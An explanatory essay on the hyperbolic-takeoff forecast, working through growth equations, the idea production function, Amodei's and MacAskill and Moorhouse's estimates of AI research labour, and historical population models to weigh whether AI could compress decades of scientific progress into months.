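# Could AI compress decades of scientific progress into months? The case for and against a hyperbolic takeoff

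## What the forecast claims and what it assumes

A hyperbolic takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the research that produces better AI, and progress then keeps accelerating. Takeoff here means the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. How long that period lasts is a separate question from when it starts. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes the same distinction.

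According to the forecast, once an AI system can do the work of top researchers, its owner can run many copies of it at once. This would increase the supply of research talent by orders of magnitude and lead to decades of scientific progress within months.

Proponents of the forecast differ on how much progress they expect, and in what fields. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think years of progress in AI itself could arrive within months or less, though they call the evidence preliminary. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, as well as staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours extends the idea to science and technology at large, but gives a milder figure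 of a century of progress in under ten years, a speed-up of a little over ten times. Twenty years of progress in six months would be a speed-up of forty times, so "decades in months" is at the strong end of what people in this debate defend.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton (Good, 1962). Its makers would teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow. The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many later writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design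 better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his argument leaves out diminishing returns. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some test of ability, that successor designs one that scores 5 points higher still, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none ever scores more than 20 points above the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general point: "The existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself." *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also raises diminishing returns against the same passage, and adds that a bottleneck, meaning an input or step that does not speed up, can hold back the whole loop.

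So the forecast needs a growth law, and most of the dispute is over which one.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

If a quantity grows exponentially and first doubles in 12 months, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If each doubling instead takes 70% as long as the one before, the first takes 12 months, the second 8.4, the third 5.9, the fourth 4.1, and so on. The times of infinitely many such doublings add up to only 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

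| Doublings completed | Size relative to the start | Months, if each doubling takes 70% as long as the last | Months, if every doubling takes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 26.3 | 36 |
| 5 | 32 | 33.3 | 60 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 38.9 | 120 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 39.97 | 240 |

Nearly all of the hyperbolic quantity's growth comes at the end, with the twentieth doubling taking about ten hours. After the first 26 months, it is 8 times its starting size and the exponential quantity is about 4.6 times its own, a difference that poor measurement could hide.

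One equation covers both kinds of growth:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+e)

Here y is the quantity, t is time, dy/dt is how fast y increases, and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, a·y^e, so the exponent e determines whether that rate rises, stays constant or falls as y increases.

- If e is negative, the growth rate falls as y rises. The quantity keeps growing, but more slowly than any exponential; with e = −1 it follows a straight line.
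- If e is zero, the growth rate stays at a and growth is exponential. Economists call this case a knife edge, because any other value of e tips the curve one way or the other.
- If e is positive, each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^e, and growth is hyperbolic. In the example e is about 0.51.

For positive e, the curve reaches infinity after a time of 1/(e·a·y₀^e), where y₀ is the starting value. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for AI research and stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

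No real process can follow the curve all the way to that date. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more exact reason in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He considers how long one turn of the loop takes, from one AI system to the improved successor that does the next round of research. If each turn takes at least some minimum time, even one day, only a finite number of turns fit in before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. Growth in their model can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

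The useful question is therefore how far a process follows the curve before leaving it. In the example, a process that leaves at month 33 has grown about thirtyfold, while one that leaves at month 39 has grown more than a thousandfold. Ord sketches a plausible path: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as the loop gets shorter, exponential growth at machine speed, and a plateau. He also warns that a rising growth rate does not necessarily mean that a quantity will become infinite at some finite date. If a quantity grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, its growth accelerates but it never becomes infinite.

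### The idea production function

To apply this to research, one needs an equation for how effort turns into progress. Economists call it an idea production function. Chan and colleagues, Ord and Cunningham and colleagues all start from a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = c·L^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology in a field, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms. L is the amount of research effort, measured in researchers. AI's research effort is measured in researcher-equivalents, each being the amount of AI work that replaces one full-time human researcher. The constant c sets the units and reflects how productive a single researcher is.

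The parallelisation exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Ord takes 1 as the upper limit, though some estimates for AI research are higher.

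The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns, or how much harder each further proportional improvement becomes as technology advances. If β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate the same staff can achieve.

Dividing λ by β gives r, the return to research. When research effort grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. 80,000 Hours applies this to AI by asking whether algorithms at least double in quality when the research effort on them doubles and the number of chips stays the same.

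The equation implies that in ordinary science, progress slows in a field with constant staff. As A rises, A^(−β) falls, and the growth rate sinks towards zero. The growth rate holds steady only if the field's staff keeps growing, and technology then grows at r times the growth rate of the staff. With r = 0.5, a field that adds 4% to its staff every year improves by 2% a year. Economists have estimated β from long records in fields such as chips and crops, which have needed ever more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

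One weakness of the whole approach is that it needs a scale for A, and researchers do not agree on one. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating of chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Any estimate of β or r therefore depends on the scale used. The phrase "twenty years of progress" depends less on the scale, because it only compares how long it takes to reach a given level before and after the speed-up. That comparison is the same on any scale that ranks the levels in the same order.

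### A one-off jump and a feedback loop

The forecast often merges two effects that are separate in the equation. One is a sudden increase in L when AI becomes good enough and its owners deploy it on a large scale. The other is a feedback loop in which research output itself increases L.

An example with invented round numbers shows the effect of the jump alone. A technology improves by 5% a year, λ and β both equal 1, and the research force grows a hundredfold overnight, then stays at that size. At first the technology improves at a rate of 500% a year. After one year it is at six times its old level, a gain that would have taken about 36 years at the old pace. But higher levels are harder to improve on, so in the tenth year the field gains only about two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and after twenty years the growth rate is back at 5%. In general, if the research force grows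 by a factor of J and then stays constant, the technology improves by a factor of J^r before its growth rate falls back to where it started.

Science could thus make decades of progress within a year without hyperbolic growth, provided that the new researchers' efforts add up without loss. The result is very sensitive to that assumption. With λ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the first year brings about eight years' worth of progress instead of 36.

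A feedback loop changes the shape of the curve. If A is the efficiency of AI software, then twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to the level of technology, L = k·A, where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

This is the earlier growth equation with e = λ − β. When λ equals β, the burst in the example does not fade and growth stays at 500% a year. When λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. When λ is smaller, the burst fades, but more slowly than it would without the loop. One of the later cases examines the evidence on whether λ exceeds β in AI research.

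The proportionality L = k·A is a simplification in which researchers grow in number but not in ability. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to gains in ability by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, and they concede that this assumption is questionable.

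The feedback loop also applies to far fewer fields than the forecast's wording suggests. Better AI algorithms enlarge the AI research force directly, and better chips do so after a delay, but discoveries in botany or materials science mostly do not. These fields get their AI labour from outside, in one or more jumps, and how long their acceleration lasts depends on how fast that supply keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, the efficiency of AI algorithms can accelerate while broad capabilities do not. In that case, an explosion in AI research would leave other sciences progressing at closer to their present pace.

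### Six assumptions

The forecast depends on six assumptions, listed here in the order they come up in the argument. Each later case tests at least one.

1. AI matches top researchers across the whole job. Research includes choosing problems and judging results as well as writing code and running analyses. If AI did nine tenths of a project in no time and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would run ten times faster and no more. Chan and colleagues report rapid gains but also clear gaps: GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

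2. Enough compute, that is, processing capacity, exists to run many copies. Here the numbers favour the forecast. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, and allowing for a factor of ten either way gives 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system will cost no more to run than present ones, and it leaves no capacity for paying customers.

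3. Many parallel workers help. This is the assumption that λ is not far below 1. A hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress a hundredfold if λ is 1, tenfold if it is 0.5 and about two and a half times if it is 0.2. History offers little guidance at this scale: as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year.

4. Ideas do not get harder to find too fast. For a one-off jump, β determines how soon the burst fades. For a feedback loop, "too fast" has an exact meaning, namely β above λ. Nor does a favourable value last for ever. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, because AI will run into physical and computational limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

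5. Experiments and other physical steps do not bind. The idea production function has no term for waiting, yet much of research consists of it. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Ord puts the time for one turn of the loop anywhere from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to the light-based process that prints the finest chips. Chan and colleagues themselves allow that AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology much, given the time that experiments and new supply chains take.

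6. Nobody slows it down. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate from research that it has in fact automated, since slow adoption or regulation may keep people in the job. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limits on how far AI capabilities may rise within a given period, and to prepare ways of pausing particular research workloads in data centres. Where a government enforced such a limit, it would cap the pace of progress whatever the values of λ and β.

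## Millions of AI researchers: the proposals of Amodei and of MacAskill and Moorhouse

Two well-known versions of the forecast rest mainly on the number and quality of AI researchers, and much less on AI improving itself. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the source of the idea's most quoted phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), supports a similar claim with a growth model. MacAskill and Moorhouse write at one point of decades of progress in "years or months", but they and Amodei argue for a roughly tenfold speed-up.

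### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, previously worked in biology and neuroscience. His essay is about the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do at a computer, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment, robots and human assistants. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together, and their owner can train groups of them further for particular tasks.

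Amodei argues that intelligence is one of several inputs to science, so the effect of adding more of it depends on the others. He borrows this idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He rejects both the view that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would solve everything within days and the view that it would add very little because data and society limit the pace of progress.

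Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. The outside world has its own speed, since cells take time to grow however clever the scientist is, and many experiments have to follow one another. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts, and the laws of physics rule out others. Amodei thinks these limits will hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he expects it to get round many of them in time, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment.

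For biology and medicine, Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. His reasoning starts from a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, which he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples are gene editing, mRNA vaccines and better microscopes. He believes that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, and he has several reasons:

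- A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not luck or long searching.
- Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier.
- Successful projects often began on small budgets, with few people expecting much from them.
- Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so different teams could pursue many at once.

This evidence can be explained in other ways. A scientist who makes one major discovery attracts better students, equipment and funding, which also make a second more likely. Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from a bacterial immune system. He writes that biologists had known of this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. In the 1980s, however, they had seen only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They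 did not show that it gave bacteria immunity until 2007, so ordinary laboratory work accounts for much of the delay.

Amodei predicts something closer to a large one-off jump in research effort, with bottlenecks limiting part of its effect, so his forecast does not depend on hyperbolic growth. In a footnote he accepts that AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but he expects this to speed up science less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will become the limit.

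In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and was already "substantially accelerating" work on the next models. He thought that one generation of AI might build the next on its own in one to two years, and that powerful AI could also be one to two years away, or considerably further. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027 and taking ten mental steps for every one that humans take. He chose the figure ("say, 50 million") for a thought experiment about national security and did not derive it from a count of chips. Amodei also sells the technology he is describing, and in 2024 he acknowledged that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits.

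### From AI labour to a century in a decade

The philosopher MacAskill and his co-author Moorhouse split the forecast into three stages. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems' abilities and the amount of AI labour grow very fast. In a technology explosion, this labour causes a large and lasting rise in the pace of technological progress. In an industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so the supply of human workers no longer limits production.

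One stage can happen without the next. AI labour speeds up technological progress only where a shortage of thinking limits research, and better technology expands industry only once robots can do the manual work. The stages also run at different speeds. In one of their examples, a set of automated factories takes two years to build a copy of itself and uses three quarters of its capacity to do so. Industrial capacity then doubles about every two and a half years, which is explosive by historical standards but still takes years rather than months.

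Their case for the intelligence explosion compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. To measure AI labour, they count how many copies of a model of fixed ability the world's chips could run. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and less than three years later a model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. The computing capacity available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates mean the AI workforce grows 25-fold a year.

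MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the AI workforce as growing 600 times faster than the human one, because an annual increase of 2,400% is 600 times an increase of 4%. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. A workforce that grows 25-fold each year doubles every 2.6 months, and one that grows 4% a year doubles in just under 18 years, so the AI workforce doubles about 80 times as fast.

The figure of 25 is shaky. Besides the price data, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a theoretical reason for it. Effective training compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and each doubling of it roughly halves the cost of running a model. But they calculate in a footnote that, for language models, halving the running cost takes a fourfold increase in effective training compute. By that rule, running costs fall only about 3.2-fold a year, and the AI workforce grows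 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. Measured prices don't settle which figure is right, because the rate at which they fall varies widely by task. Chan and colleagues cite yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, partly because of cheaper hardware. With either figure, the AI workforce grows far faster than 4% a year.

For the technology explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With human research effort growing 4% a year, technology then improves by 1.25% a year, and over a century it improves about 3.5-fold. They calculate how much research effort it would take to get the same improvement in ten years:

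1. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years this multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29.
3. Together, effort must rise about 620-fold over the decade.

They then estimate how much research effort AI could supply. The ten years begin when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing by then and AI sets off no feedback loop in software. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. (Later in the paper they put the low estimate at ten billion-fold, but their table supports ten million.)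 Even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

They have become more cautious about when the decade starts. In the original version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they thought it fairly likely that AI would match the best human researchers "within the coming years". The current web version has "the coming decade or two" instead.

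MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not depend on AI improving itself, which they give roughly even odds. Their values of λ and β imply a return to research, r, of only 0.31, so technology as a whole could not sustain its own acceleration. Progress instead stays fast because the research workforce keeps growing as companies add chips and improve algorithms.

The result depends on λ staying at 0.75 however large the workforce becomes. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, in which the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, so that each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the pace instead of multiplying it. The two equations give similar results for small changes from today's level of effort, but very different results for large ones. If β is ignored, a ten million-fold increase in effort makes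 progress about 180,000 times faster with λ = 0.75, but only 13 times faster with the logarithm. Effort would reach that level only at the end of the decade, so the average speed-up over the ten years with the logarithm would be about sevenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that "the case no longer seems clear" with this equation, especially once diminishing returns are included again.

Whether AI could compress decades of progress into months depends on the choice of equation. With λ = 0.75, a fortyfold speed-up (twenty years in six months) requires an immediate 137-fold increase in research effort. With the logarithmic equation, it requires an increase by a factor of about 4 × 10^22, which no conceivable number of chips could supply. Past growth has been too slow to distinguish between the two equations.

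### Counting the copies

How many AI researchers could a company run? A simple calculation with round numbers shows what the answer depends on. The inputs are illustrative:

- The company has 100,000 AI chips.
- Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second.
- The chips achieve 20% of this in practice, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.
- The model needs 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. This corresponds to a model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) for each token, with two operations per parameter.
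- A human researcher thinks at a pace of 10 tokens a second, about three times as fast as ordinary speech.

The chips together perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.2 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, they produce 10^8 tokens a second, enough for 10 million thinkers at 10 tokens a second each.

This is close to the 20 million that Chan and colleagues derive from OpenAI's token output, a calculation that implies a human pace of 17 tokens a second. In the main text of their paper, they claim only that one leading developer could run the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers".

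The company can trade the number of copies against their speed, since both depend on the same supply of tokens. It could run 10 million copies at human pace, 1 million at ten times human pace, or 100,000 at a hundred times. Amodei's 50 million geniuses working at ten times human pace would need about 5 million chips of this kind.

The speed of human thought, measured in tokens, is a guess, as is the number of tokens a research task requires. Current models often reach an answer by reasoning at length, making several attempts and checking them. If a task needs a hundred times more tokens than the calculation assumes, the estimate falls from 10 million thinkers to 100,000. A model ten times larger would also reduce the estimate tenfold.

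How much the remaining number of copies would speed up research depends on how many researchers the field already has. Leading AI companies employ only thousands, taken here as 5,000, while MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world's research workforce at roughly 10 million. The table shows the initial speedup if all the copies joined one workforce or the other, assuming λ = 0.75 and no delays from experiments.

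| Change to the inputs | Thinkers | Speed of leading AI research | Speed of all research worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | about 300 times | 1.7 times |
| Model ten times larger | 1 million | about 50 times | 1.07 times |
| Tasks need a hundred times more tokens | 100,000 | about 10 times | 1.01 times |
| Both | 10,000 | 2.3 times | 1.001 times |

Ten million AI researchers would therefore vastly outnumber the humans in a small field like AI research, but they would only double the workforce of all science. A fortyfold speed-up across all of science would require about 1.4 billion researcher-equivalents. Amodei's 50 million geniuses, counted as 500 million because of their speed, would make research about 19 times faster by the same formula. His own tenfold estimate is lower, as one would expect given how seriously he takes the limiting factors.

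Proponents can answer that the workforce would not stay at 10 million for long. If it grows 25-fold a year, it reaches 1.4 billion after about eighteen months. Growth at that rate would make up even the thousandfold loss in the last row of the table in a little over two years, and growth of 8-fold a year would do so in a little over three. Chan and colleagues make a similar point, that once AI has fully automated AI research, efficiency gains at the present pace would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The population of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

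This is a good answer to uncertainty about today's numbers. It works less well if the cost of each task also keeps rising, which could well happen for two reasons. The figure of 25 assumes that the model's ability stays fixed, but companies generally use their newest models, which can cost more to run. Harder research problems may also need longer reasoning.

Chan and colleagues also argue that the number of researchers matters, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many as today. That is plausible, but it is a claim about losing researchers. Trammell's equation also predicts a severe slowdown if most researchers leave, yet it predicts modest gains from adding millions.

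### From copies to top researchers

The headcount doesn't measure the quality of the work. Copies of one model differ much less than human researchers do in training, temperament and the mistakes they make. If 50 researchers each have an independent 10% chance of spotting the flaw in a popular theory, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 99.5%. If the researchers are copies that tend to miss the flaw for the same reason, the chance stays near 10%.

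Averaging the copies' opinions does not solve the problem. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, the average opinion of a million copies is no more reliable than that of ten independent people. Correlated errors mostly make the copies worse at choosing and checking ideas. A million copies can still do a great deal of work if each runs a different simulation or attempts a different proof.

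Amodei expects owners to train different groups of copies for different tasks, which would bring back some variety. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that one AI system could be an expert in many sciences and connect ideas that human specialists keep apart. They also cite the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers arises because the most able people enter research first, so average ability falls as the field grows. The millionth copy is as able as the first, so λ could be closer to 1 for AI than for people. But equally able copies may still make the same errors, and neither Amodei nor MacAskill and Moorhouse measure how much specially trained versions of one model differ in what they overlook.

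A large number of ordinary researchers may also fail to replace a few exceptional ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, and "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves for the world's side, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, but Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that a gain in ability can be worth a vast number of extra people, so counting copies understates what smarter AI could do. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius.

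The headcount is too low if AI ends up somewhat better than the best scientists, but if it ends up somewhat worse, millions of copies may not make up the difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, measured mainly by citations. If one top researcher is worth a hundred ordinary ones, 10 million AI researchers of ordinary ability equal 100,000 top researchers, and only where quantity can replace quality. The chess game is an extreme case, though, because all the players on one side had to agree on a single move, whereas scientists can divide a problem among themselves.

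Proponents reply that a company can exchange quantity for quality by running fewer copies of a larger model, or by giving each copy longer to think. This is possible, and the table shows the tradeoff. Whether it produces a top researcher depends on whether AI can reach that level at all. Amodei assumes that it can in his definition of powerful AI.

AI could become able to carry out studies before it can judge well what to study. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that tests of AI research consist of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while human researchers also have to choose between directions. If people still had to make those choices, they would soon hold up the AI's work. Suppose each copy of the AI needs ten minutes of human guidance for every eight hours of work. One person working an eight-hour day could then guide 48 copies, and 5,000 people could guide 240,000, which would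 leave most of the 10 million copies idle.

Amodei answers that AI will take over this part too. He compares powerful AI to a principal investigator, the scientist who runs a laboratory and tells graduate students which experiments to do. Chan and colleagues offer some early evidence. In some situations, AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. An automated system has also generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues caution that workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference.

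Picking the best idea from a list is still easier than deciding which ideas to put on the list. Chan and colleagues attribute much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding to training on problems where a computer can quickly check the answer. A scientist may wait years to learn whether a research programme was a good choice, so developers have far less feedback for training AI to make that kind of judgement.

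Finally, the copies need chips that their owner could use for something else, such as serving customers, training the next model or running experiments. Of these uses, experiments matter most for AI research. If a company sets aside half of its 100,000 chips for experiments, its 5,000 human researchers have ten chips each. If it uses the other half to run 5 million AI researchers, and they share the same experimental chips, each has a hundredth of a chip, or a thousandth of what a human researcher had before.

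In the web version of their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that they expect a significant fraction of AI capacity to go into research, but not most of it. At their rate of growth, using a tenth of the capacity instead of all of it delays the forecast by less than nine months. They also expect AI to learn more from each experiment, since it could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers could draw more conclusions from small experiments, use better software to run experiments with less computing power, or look for improvements that need no experiment. They call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because nobody knows whether small experiments will keep predicting how the largest models behave. The problem hardly arises in pure mathematics, since most of the computing an AI mathematician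 needs goes into its own reasoning.

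## World population and output: a hyperbolic curve that ended

Human history contains a slower version of the feedback loop behind the forecast of a hyperbolic takeoff. For thousands of years, better technology made it possible to feed more people, who came up with more inventions. World population seems to have grown at a rising percentage rate for much of that time, but the rate peaked in the 1960s and began to fall.

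### The doomsday formula

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. At t = 2026.87, the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. That date is Friday, 13 November 2026, which is von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020). The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way, but the fit was serious, and the population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

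Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues reasoned that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. In their formula, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the population becomes infinite.

The table compares the formula with recorded and projected population. The population figures for 1960 and 1980 come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates and projections.

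| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, record (billions) | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% | 1% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% | 0.8% |

For 13 November 2026 itself, the projections give about 8.3 billion people and the same growth rate of roughly 0.8% a year.

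Population growth began to slow decades before the population fell below the formula's prediction. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), but the population was still above the prediction in 1994, as Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* It had grown faster than predicted around 1960, and the slowdown took a quarter of a century to cancel out the excess.

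### More people, more ideas

Kremer used two assumptions to explain why population growth might accelerate. The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that any number of people can use an idea once one person has had it. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, the population grows until income per head falls back to its old level. Population growth therefore follows technological growth, which is proportional to the number of people. In the growth equation introduced earlier, this means e = 1, almost exactly the value implied by von Foerster's formula.

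Kremer also considered a more general version, which has the same form as the idea production function if the whole population counts as research effort. If land accounts for a third of output, the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to the power λ − β/3. β is divided by three because income per head falls only slowly as more people share the same land, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same income. Growth is therefore hyperbolic whenever r, the return to research, is above 1/3. In the AI software loop described earlier, doubling technology only doubles the number of researchers, so r has to be above 1.

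Kremer's calibration of this version implies λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r is 2. The values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for modern technology give an r of only 0.31, slightly too low for acceleration even in Kremer's model. Much of the difference arises because Kremer treats everyone as a potential inventor and uses population growth of 1% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse count research effort, which has grown by up to 4% a year. If it took more effort to produce the same progress, the return to that effort must have been lower.

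To test the theory, Kremer compared population with its later growth rate in 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. He estimated that the population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.073% a year between the year 1 and 1600.

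This pattern alone doesn't show that more people caused faster growth, since something else could have accelerated both technology and population. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas from melting ice separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. If population drives invention, the regions with the most land should have advanced fastest, because they started with the most people.

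By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre. The Americas came second with 0.36, and mainland Australia third with 0.026. Tasmania, with at most 5,000 people, lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population made no difference to technology, there would have been a 1 in 24 chance that the technological ranking of the four regions still inhabited matched their order of size.

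This is suggestive, but four regions make a small sample, and they differed in the plants and animals available for farming. The model explains the order of the regions better than the size of the gaps between them. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of the figure he recorded.

### Why the loop broke

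Kremer's model can also explain why the acceleration ended. Technology can improve faster and faster, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per head rises instead of falling back to its old level.

Richer families then tend to have fewer children. Kremer cites reasons from other economists: higher wages mean parents give up more income to care for children, especially as women's earnings rise, and parents put more into each child's education. This fall in births is part of the demographic transition. Output kept growing, but it no longer made the number of people who might have ideas grow faster.

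Von Foerster and colleagues expected that holding the population steady would require deliberate control. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to bring the average family down to just above two children. The world average has since fallen close to that level. In most countries, this happened because parents wanted smaller families.

Societies still kept the number of researchers growing faster than the population by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot rise above 100%.

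### How AI could restore it

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Scott Alexander (2019) suggests that AI could revive the loop by turning money into researchers. Economic output would pay for chips, the chips would run AI researchers, and their ideas would raise output, which would pay for more chips. A person takes at least two decades to become a researcher, whereas a factory can make a chip in months. The human population never grew much faster than 2% a year, while by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the computing capacity for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

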